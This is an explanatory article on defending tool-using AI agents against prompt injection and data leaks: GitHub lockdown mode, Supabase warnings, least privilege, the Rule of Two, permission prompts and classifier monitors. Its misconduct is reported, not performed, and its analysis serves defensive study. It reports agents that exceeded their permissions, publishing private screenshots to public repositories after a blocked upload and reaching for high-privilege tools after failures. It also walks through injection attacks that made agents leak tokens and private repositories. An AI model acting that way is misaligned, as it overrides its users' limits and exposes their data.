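*Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (Classmethod, 2026) describes a hands-on test in August 2026 that suggests the lookup still fails for some users. The tester requested two issues from the tool server's own public repository. The server returned the first, written by an outsider, in full with lockdown off and, as the tester had hoped, returned an error with lockdown on. But the tester got the same error for the second issue, whose author presumably had push access. According to the error message, the tester's token was not allowed to look up the author's permissions. The tester guessed that the server blocks an item whenever it can't complete the lookup, and kerobbi's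 description of the code supports that guess.

The server couldn't identify the author of either issue, so it withheld both. The test therefore doesn't show that lockdown mode can tell an outsider from a collaborator. Blocking when in doubt is safer, and with a token like this one it would also keep out text from an attacker's own repository. But it makes lockdown mode of little use for reading other people's projects. The tester concluded that the mode suits collaborators who want to protect their own repository.

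Even there, lockdown mode can defeat the purpose of the request. The owner of pacman wanted the agent to look at the open issues, and on a public project, many of those come from strangers. GitHub lists several automated jobs that need lockdown mode off, including sorting new issues, detecting spam and drafting plans from user reports. It considers turning the mode off safe if the workflow has other suitable controls.

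Lockdown mode has also had a security flaw. According to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the flaw affected servers that several people shared over a network. The server kept the first user's credentials and used them for everyone's lockdown checks. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.2. The flaw resembled Hardy's confused deputy because the server used one person's authority on behalf of others.

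### Supabase's warnings

GitHub's rule about authors is hard to apply in a database server. The server returns rows from a table, and a row may not show whether a customer or an employee wrote the text. The developer who built the table may know, but would have to supply that information to the tool server.

General Analysis used this in its July 2025 demonstration. A developer asks Cursor for the latest support tickets, and the agent's database role, service_role, can read every row. An attacker has filed a ticket that includes instructions addressed to the agent. The instructions, as Willison quotes them, are to read a table named integration_tokens and add all its contents to the ticket as a new message.

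The agent reads the attacker's text, queries the private table, and writes the tokens it finds into the table of support messages. The attacker only has to open the ticket, as any customer can, to read them.

Supabase disputed part of how people described this case. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) says that the tool server does not bypass the database's row-level rules, but that it may run with higher privileges, as it did here. So the agent's role was exempt from the rules, which themselves contained no bug. The company also said that no customer had reported a leak through the tool server.

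Supabase's main change to the server was to wrap database query results in a warning that tells the model not to follow any commands inside them. The company tested this on less capable models, which are easier to mislead, to check that the attack would fail. It also tried using language models to identify dangerous content. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" in its post, Supabase concludes that these approaches "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The post gives no figures for the reduction, but the admission is easier to believe because the company had an interest in claiming more for its work.

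The warning is likely to fail sometimes, because it reaches the model as text in the same context as the ticket, and the model may follow the ticket instead. Supabase publishes the server's code, so an attacker can read the exact warning and write a ticket designed to overcome it. Testing on weak models doesn't rule out such an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past Spotlighting, a similar defence, with attacks adapted to it.

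Supabase's preferred remedy was to keep agents away from production data (the live data of a product in use) altogether. It told developers to connect agents to a development database or an anonymised copy instead. But the same post notes that many people who build software by describing it to an AI have no separate copy and work directly on the live database. They would have to change how they work before the remedy could help them.

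The post also recommends approving each tool call by hand, keeping a log of queries and limiting which tools the model can use. The server already offered a read-only mode and a mode that limits access to one project. For companies that run the whole system, including the model, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do.

At that time, users had to run the tool server themselves or rely on another company's copy. Supabase now hosts a copy, so it can update the warnings for everyone who connects to it. Supabase's setup instructions still begin by referring users to the security advice.

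### How few tools filter anything

Few companies have tried as much as GitHub and Supabase. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Arizona State University, examined 20 tool servers picked at random from a list of the most popular ones. The companies behind the services maintain 12 of the 20, and the sample includes GitHub's and Supabase's servers. The study covered up to ten tools from each server, 177 in total.

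Researchers built a system that uses a language model to predict which tools could carry an attacker's instructions to an agent. It reads only what a server publishes about its tools, such as names, descriptions and input formats. The system flagged 143 tools, and the researchers then read the source code of each. They found that 132 applied no sanitization, 5 applied some, and only 6 applied it effectively. Effective sanitization included pattern-based filters and deliberately returning very little data.

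Some of the other flagged tools were also hard to attack, but usually by accident. A tool might return only a number, such as an identifier, a count or a status code, because its job required nothing more, and a number can't contain an attacker's instructions.

To confirm a vulnerability, the researchers first put a harmless marker where an outsider could write, such as the body of an issue, and checked whether the tool returned it. They then replaced the marker with a real injection in their own running copy of the server, so that nobody else's agent could encounter it. They confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable this way, but did not show that the other 82 were safe. Testing some of those would have required a paid account or affected other people, and the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out a vulnerability in the rest.

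In the study behind the figure of 95, a tool counts as vulnerable if an attacker's text can pass through it and reach the model in a form that still works as an instruction, even if no model obeys it. This definition makes sense for tool servers, because their developers don't choose the model, but the figure doesn't measure how often leaks happen. It also includes tools that could hardly work otherwise, such as web page readers, which have to return what strangers have written.

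The researchers judged each tool on its own, so the study leaves out leaks that depend on a combination of tools or servers. It covered only popular servers with public source code, so others may do better or worse.

The system examined each field in a tool's response separately and found easily overlooked places for instructions, such as pull request titles and the biographies in GitHub users' profiles. Other people can write text in these fields too. User profiles are not among the seven operations that GitHub lists for lockdown mode.

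Zhang and colleagues advise developers to start by making tools return less data. If an agent needs to know how many issues are open, the tool should return the number without the issues' text. This removes the risk from that call however persuasive the attacker is, but it can't help when the user wants to know what the issues contain.

For those cases, they recommend recording where the text came from and keeping it separate from the server's own output, so that the application can tell the two apart. GitHub has taken a step in this direction by including a package of labels in its server's code, which can mark how trustworthy and how confidential the content of a tool result is. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, an index of software packages, the package only defines the labels and the enforcement "lives in a separate service", so the labels don't block anything unless another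 program acts on them.

### The measures against three test leaks

The table shows how each measure affects the three test leaks, assuming only GitHub's server has it. Leak A runs from a public issue to a public pull request, leak B from an issue to an email, and leak C from an email to a pull request.

| Measure | Leak A | Leak B | Leak C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Stops recognisable credentials | No effect on the email | Stops recognisable credentials |
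| Default sanitization | Removes hidden instructions | Removes hidden instructions | No effect |
| Lockdown mode | Withholds the issue if a covered tool fetches it | Withholds the issue if a covered tool fetches it | No effect |
| Warnings like Supabase's | Make success less likely | Make success less likely | No effect |
| Minimal output | Works if the task doesn't need the issue's text | Works if the task doesn't need the issue's text | No effect |
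| Provenance labels | Work if the application enforces them | Work if the application enforces them | Work if the application enforces them |

Lockdown mode does best against leaks A and B because it stops visible instructions and protects any kind of private data. It does nothing about leak C, but provenance labels could help. The server could mark the contents of a private repository as confidential, and the application could then refuse to put them into a public pull request. These labels are the only entry in the last column that could protect data other than credentials, and they require a change to the application as well.

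### Private screenshots, and no attacker

Most of these measures assume that somebody has planted instructions, but the leaks that the security company Glow reported on 29 September 2026 didn't require any. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that its researchers found developers' agents had published on GitHub. The images came from over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company and one of the world's largest technology companies.

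In the cases that Glow investigated, a developer asked an agent to change how a screen looked and to show reviewers pictures from before and after. People can attach pictures to a pull request on GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line tool had no way to attach them. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが​スクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), the agents first tried a private repository in the developer's personal account, but the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the pictures. The agents then created a public repository and put the pictures there.

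Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 and working on a version of Minesweeper. The agent worked out that pictures from the private repository would appear broken to reviewers, and that it had to keep extra files out of that repository. It wrote that the only way to meet both requirements was to host the pictures elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". Opus 5 is among the models that best resist prompt injection, but that didn't prevent this leak, because there was no injection and the agent published private work while trying to do what its user had asked.

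Some of the pictures showed sensitive information, including a utility company's billing records and a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill, a set of reusable instructions. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of which showed features weeks or months from release.

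GitHub's defences could have done little about this. Lockdown mode and sanitization remove text written by outsiders, and these leaks involved none. Glow warns that scanners for secrets generally read text, not images, and the agents were using the command line rather than the tool server. Employers had trouble noticing the leaks because in 93% of cases the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames.

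Glow sells security products, and Mynavi News points out that Glow has not published how it found and counted the images. Glow also has not said whether outsiders downloaded any. The total is therefore hard to check, although the laboratory test makes the explanation credible.

On 1 September, four weeks before Glow's report, GitHub added file attachments to its command-line tool. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* still described the function as missing, but Mynavi News reports that version 2.99.0 can attach files to pull requests, issues and comments. The new option does not work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. Elsewhere, it lets agents share files with reviewers privately, which no filter on the tool server would have made possible. It doesn't prevent an agent from creating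 a public repository, and agents that saved the old workaround as a skill may keep using it until somebody deletes the skill.

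## Limiting what the agent may reach

An agent that lacks permission to create public repositories can't publish screenshots in one, whatever workaround it has saved. Security engineers call this approach least privilege. Under this principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975, each part of a system should hold only the rights its job requires. Filters on a tool server are meant to keep an attacker's text away from the model. Least privilege reduces the damage when some of that text gets through or the model blunders on its own.

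The principle is easiest to apply to a program that does the same job every day, because an administrator can work out once what the program needs, whereas a general agent gets a new job with every message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they are flexible, and that this tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start. It lists five things to limit: the tools an agent can see, its use of tools that the current step doesn't need, the arguments of each call, the amount of data that comes back, and the authority that passes to any sub-agent.

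People were granting excess permissions long before AI agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that run in repositories. It also cites a security vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

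### Limits set in advance

Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that an agent can call when a user connects it to GitHub with a classic token that has the usual "repo" scope. Of these, 16 make changes, and the agent can use them all on any repository open to the user. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two of these tools, both read-only. A fine-grained token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the leak of May 2025. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that may concern another repository. The user then has to create a new token each time or settle for a broad one.

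GitHub's server hides tools that a classic token doesn't cover, to reduce clutter and prevent failed calls. This filter works by type of action, so it doesn't limit which repositories the agent can reach. It would have left the tools used in the leak available, because the "repo" scope covers reading and writing in all of the user's repositories. Users who sign in to the hosted server through OAuth, a standard for letting one program act in another service, can start with fewer permissions, because the server requests further scopes when a tool needs them. But *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a type of operation without fixing its details. For example, permission to open pull requests covers a pull request with any text in it.

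Supabase offers three fixed limits on its tool server. Read-only mode prevents changes to the database, project-scoped mode confines the agent to one project, and feature groups restrict which tools it can use. Read-only mode would have stopped the attack that General Analysis demonstrated, because the agent's last step was to write stolen tokens into a table of support messages. Project-scoped mode would not have helped, because the support tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

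Supabase still considers prompt injection the main danger in read-only mode, because an instruction in the data can make the agent reveal personal information. If the agent can also send email, it can email that information to an outsider. Supabase prefers to keep agents off production data, which is more dependable because the agent then has nothing private to send.

There may also be no single minimum set of permissions to grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu called a set of permissions minimal if it was enough for a task and no other sufficient set allowed only part of what it allowed. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and about 3% of tasks in Google's had at least two minimal sets, neither of which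 contained the other.

For example, an agent that has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writing to BigQuery. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. An owner worried about leaks would probably prefer the first, while one worried about tampering would probably prefer the second. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real users face this choice.

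### One repository per session

Invariant Labs wanted a limit that adapts to the agent's work. Its sample rule lets an agent use any repository the token covers, but only one per session. The agent's first repository call determines which one, so the user doesn't have to choose in advance. After that, Invariant Labs' software compares the repository and owner named in each call with those in earlier calls, and raises a violation if either differs.

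The table applies the rule to the leak from ukend0464's account.

| Agent's call | Repository | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| List the open issues | pacman | Allowed |
| Read the planted issue | pacman | Allowed |
| Read a private repository | Jupiter Star, for example | Stopped, because the repository differs |
| Commit text and open a pull request | pacman | Has no contents of private repositories to publish |

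The model still reads the attacker's instructions and tries to follow them, but the rule stops the attempt before the private contents enter the context. It works just as well with a model that follows every injected instruction. The rule may not cover a search across all of a user's repositories, because such a search may not name a particular repository for the rule to compare. Unless the policy treats searches separately, the agent could still learn the names of the private repositories and publish them.

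The rule blocks a lot of ordinary work, although Invariant Labs claims that it maintains full functionality within authorised boundaries. An agent couldn't fix a bug in a shared library and then update the program that uses it, or move an issue to the project where it belongs. Comparing the test settings of two public projects would also raise a violation, although it puts no private data at risk. The usual way of contributing to someone else's project would fail too, because a contributor commits changes to a personal copy of the repository and then proposes them to the original, which has a different owner.

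The user can start a new session for the second repository, but then has to carry over whatever the agent learned in the first session. If the user pastes in the agent's notes, those notes may contain an injection.

A leak can also happen within one repository. Public repositories on GitHub have some private parts, such as alerts about unfixed security flaws, which only the project's maintainers can see. If the agent has a tool for reading these alerts, an attacker could plant an issue with instructions to copy them into a public comment. Every call would name the same repository, so the rule would allow them all.

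The rule does better than GitHub's own measures against the three test leaks. It stops leaks A and B when the agent moves from the public issue to the private repository, and leak C when the agent moves from the private repository to the public pull request. But it fails if leak C is changed slightly so that the attacker's instructions arrive by email and the data leaves by email. The agent then uses only one repository, a private one chosen by the attacker. The rule would also have missed the VS Code leak, which involved only one repository.

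### Meta's Rule of Two

A broader rule would count kinds of access instead of repositories. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. Meta based the rule on a similarly named policy for Google's Chromium browser and Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule's last property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent can make, as well as sending data out.

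When a task requires all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and at a minimum a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. The agent can also start a new session with an empty context. Changing what the agent can do within a session can also be safe if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could research a question on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

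Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which would normally have all three properties. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The agent in the GitHub case also had all three properties. A token limited to the pacman repository would have removed its access to private data, and a read-only token would have removed its ability to publish.

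Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, in which three circles overlap. The centre is labelled "Danger" and each overlap of two circles is labelled "Safe". That second label is too generous, because every pair can do harm:

- With A and B, an agent that reads a planted message and the user's accounts could give the user a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a payment.
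- With A and C, an agent without private data could post spam or abuse under its user's name.
- With B and C, an agent can leak data without any attacker, as the agents that published internal screenshots did.

Meta's text states limits on the rule that the diagram leaves out. It says that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in answers, and that it supplements least privilege. It claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection. For leaks caused by an attacker, that claim holds if the developer classifies every tool correctly, which can be hard. For example, a tool that loads images seems only to read data, but it can also send data out in an image's address.

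Parkinson and colleagues propose building the Rule of Two into the program that issues an agent's credentials. The agent starts with little access and requests more as it works. Each extra permission costs a number of units per minute from a limited budget, which slowly refills. A request that would give the session all three properties fails whatever the budget. The price rises as the session approaches that point, through the multiplier

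s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the three properties that the session already has. With one property the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and with all three it would be infinite. In the paper's example, permission to read has a weight of 1 and permission to write a weight of 3. An agent that has read public issues has one property, so adding access to a public project's code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding the right to change that code as well brings in a second property, and the two permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12.

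The agent sees these prices before it acts. In the example, it reads the code for six minutes, takes write access for another six and then gives up both permissions. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for asking twice. Taking both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

A session keeps its properties after the agent gives up the access that introduced them, because private text stays in the context. In a simulated attack modelled on the GitHub case, the injected agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. It could not open a public pull request while it had this access or afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and do not present the simulation as evidence. Nobody has yet shown that models respond sensibly to such prices. The design also blocks a user who has read public issues and wants to move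 private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

### Cutting the way out

OpenAI took a blunter approach with Lockdown Mode, which removes most of the routes by which ChatGPT could send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations' accounts on 13 February, and personal accounts began to receive it in June. The lockdown mode on GitHub's tool server keeps outsiders' text from reaching the model, whereas OpenAI's lets such text in and restricts what can leave.

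In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data out of OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web or download files, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, and agent mode are off.

These restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement, so a more persuasive injection can't lift them. But they don't stop the model from being misled, and an instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that they prevent every leak, since data may still escape through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

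Apps are the most important exception. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and app write actions that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, the administrator decides which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable write actions, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, which they can't do for a pull request on a public repository.

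Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate setting lets developers limit Codex to certain websites and types of web request. A list of allowed websites can fail if the code that checks it is faulty, as it was in VS Code.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and they can switch it off for a single chat. Someone who does so to finish an urgent task loses the protection for that task.

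### Agents that reach for more

Broad permissions would matter less, at least when no attacker was involved, if agents reliably chose the narrowest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with low privileges and three with high. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection, and the agent had up to five turns.

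Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios, even though low-privilege alternatives were still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Models used high-privilege tools more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Newer models may do better, but the pattern resembles the screenshot leaks, in which agents created public repositories after a private one had failed.

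Training can make an agent less likely to use more access than its task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a trained model stayed within the necessary permissions and finished its task in all 1,020 attempts at types of task it hadn't been trained on. The untrained model did so in 689. That result comes from the most stable of three training runs, and on a routine set of tasks the models from the other two succeeded only about 86% of the time. An attacker may also be able to persuade a trained model to exceed the necessary permissions, so training can't replace a limit that other software enforces.

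### Policies written for each task

Few users will write a new set of permissions for every request, so several research groups have a language model write them. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a separate model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model never reads emails, issues or web pages while writing, so an attacker's text can't influence that policy. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the policy.

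For example, a user might ask an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and an attacker could use it to send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a transaction from last week.

The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks in simulated banking, travel and office software, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks in more realistic applications. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, and lists of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On the full Toolathlon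 set, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the lists 32.4%.

With Sapien, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than it did without any policy, and its success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer hadn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

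Other systems burden users much more. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo by presenting each with calls that the task didn't need and recording which it would allow. Harmful calls counted for more, so an irreversible payment had 27 times the weight of an unnecessary look at a calendar. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defences' decisions.

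| Defence | Unneeded privilege left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of privilege open, yet Progent caused no tasks to fail and AC4A caused more than a third to fail. A defence can therefore disrupt an agent's work without being especially strict. With a smaller model making the decisions, Progent lowered the task completion rate by five percentage points and AC4A by 46. Auto mode, in which Claude Code approves or rejects calls without asking the user, was the most permissive, but Sharma and colleagues could test it on only some of the calls.

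For comparison, the researchers wrote a policy from the benchmark's own answers, specifying the exact arguments of each call. It left 0.2% of the unneeded privilege open and allowed, on average, 91% of the calls a task required. A tight policy is therefore possible for these tasks when its writer knows the solution beforehand, but deriving one from a short request is difficult.

That difficulty grows when the work is unfamiliar. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that develops its policies from sample tasks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, an agent without any defence completed 76.7% of the test tasks. It completed 60% with policies developed on similar tasks and 10% with policies developed on another benchmark, AgentDojo.

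Some requests contain too little information to write a precise policy. If a user asks an agent to fix the bug described in issue 19, the necessary steps depend on text that a stranger may have written. Sapien can wait until the agent has read the issue and then fill in that part of the policy, but Tiffany and colleagues count such cases as successes for the attacker, because the attacker's text may shape the rules. If the request is as vague as "handle my inbox", Sapien writes a broad policy that may permit harmful calls. The user could list the permitted senders, recipients and actions instead, but many people hand their inbox to an agent to avoid that work.

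## Asking a person to confirm each action

A user who gives an agent access to their inbox without writing any rules can still decide case by case if the application asks for confirmation before each action. This leaves the decision to the one person who knows what the request meant. But tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people decide badly when they have to do it often.

### What the user sees

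When the model produces a tool call, the application holds it back and shows the user a dialog that describes it. The user can refuse the call, allow it once or always allow calls of that kind. "Always allow" saves a rule, and the application then lets every matching call through without asking. If the rule covers the tool that opens pull requests, it also allows a pull request containing text from a private repository.

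Applications differ in when they ask for confirmation. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code's default then was to let the agent read files freely but require it to ask before changing anything or running a command, apart from a few safe commands. The agent therefore did not ask the user before reading a private file into its context, only before taking later actions.

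*Tools* (2026), a page of the current Model Context Protocol specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. It also recommends that applications show the user a call's inputs before sending it, to avoid data exfiltration. Neither recommendation is binding, because technical standards use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason. The page also leaves the form of user interaction open. The November 2025 version of the specification had the same wording on human approval.

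A tool server can also request confirmation, because the current specification lets it respond to a call by requesting more input, which the application collects from the user. GitHub's server could do this before it publishes anything, as one Hacker News commenter wanted, but it would depend on the application to show the request.

### Why ask the user

The user knows what they asked the agent to do, information the tool server lacks. In the GitHub case, the owner would probably have refused to confirm an action that published a salary and a plan to move abroad.

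*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened, as well as whether it is within the agent's permissions. Meta's Rule of Two also allows a person's approval as a safeguard for the riskiest agents.

### How well people check

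Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions they approved were probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they do object when asked about what they want done.

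To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later group. Testers might also have taken more care with their own projects than in a test environment. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own software, but the study would have to have underestimated the refusal rate by a lot for the prompts to be good protection.

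People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke instructions.

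Both studies used short sessions in which bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to how an injection would reach a real user.

Many people switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything.

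*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handle files and counts the user's review as a contributing factor to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the application approved actions automatically because the user had chosen that over answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had little basis for a decision. Supabase warns users who approve calls by hand that fatigue "will happen".

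Attentive users can miss a leak too, because each call may look harmless on its own. In an example by Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. To spot the leak, the user would have to remember the restriction and know how the agent made the file.

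Approval dialogs can mislead people. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an agent. An agent that runs overnight or in an automated workflow may also have nobody to ask for approval.

### Asking less often

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. According to Yan's summary, current systems often make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated review they can't inspect. An application can avoid some of these approvals by asking only when the agent crosses a boundary.

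Claude Code reduces permission prompts by running commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files they can change and which internet domains they can contact. Commands run without a prompt inside those limits, and the user sees one only when the agent tries to reach something outside them. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

Fewer prompts may keep people more alert, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's study also offers little evidence that fewer prompts help. For a second group of participants, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than those who were asked to approve every action.

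A third group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the application asked them about excessive actions, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan's agent overreached without any attacker, so the study measures how people judge an agent's own initiative rather than how they respond to an injection.

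The sandbox's list of permitted domains also could not have separated the private repositories from the public pull request in the GitHub case, because both were on the same site.

### Showing what is about to leave

An application could ask for confirmation only when private data is about to leave, and show the data and its destination. In the GitHub case, the owner would then have seen a single dialog showing private details about to go to a public page. However, the destination doesn't always reveal a leak, as the approved auditor in the invoice example shows.

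Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. They gave 20 people each of four interfaces, and every participant made 12 decisions. The last interface contained the same facts as the full log but gathered the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows.

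| What the user saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

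People took about twice as long with the better interfaces, and even with the best one they approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Its estimated advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

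Software has to work out an action's consequence before an application can show it to the person confirming. The researchers' monitor records every tool call and tracks which files the agent made from which data. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless requests. When the researchers let it block actions without asking anyone, harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks.

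The people and the monitor faced different scenarios, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Still, if the monitor can reliably identify a forbidden transfer, it makes little sense to ask a tired user whether to allow it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor should decide the clear cases and refer those where it lacks evidence to a person. The monitor also needs complete records. Of 80 violations that built up over several steps, it detected 69 with all the records and 51 with some missing.

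### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, software now usually approves the agent's actions, rather than a person. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A classifier, which is another language model, judges most other tool calls. According to Anthropic, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reviews the same evidence again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

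The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. It therefore doesn't read the planted issue, which avoids much of the risk that the same text would mislead a second model. But it also can't always determine where the agent got a name or a value. A separate check scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one.

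Anthropic has published several error rates.

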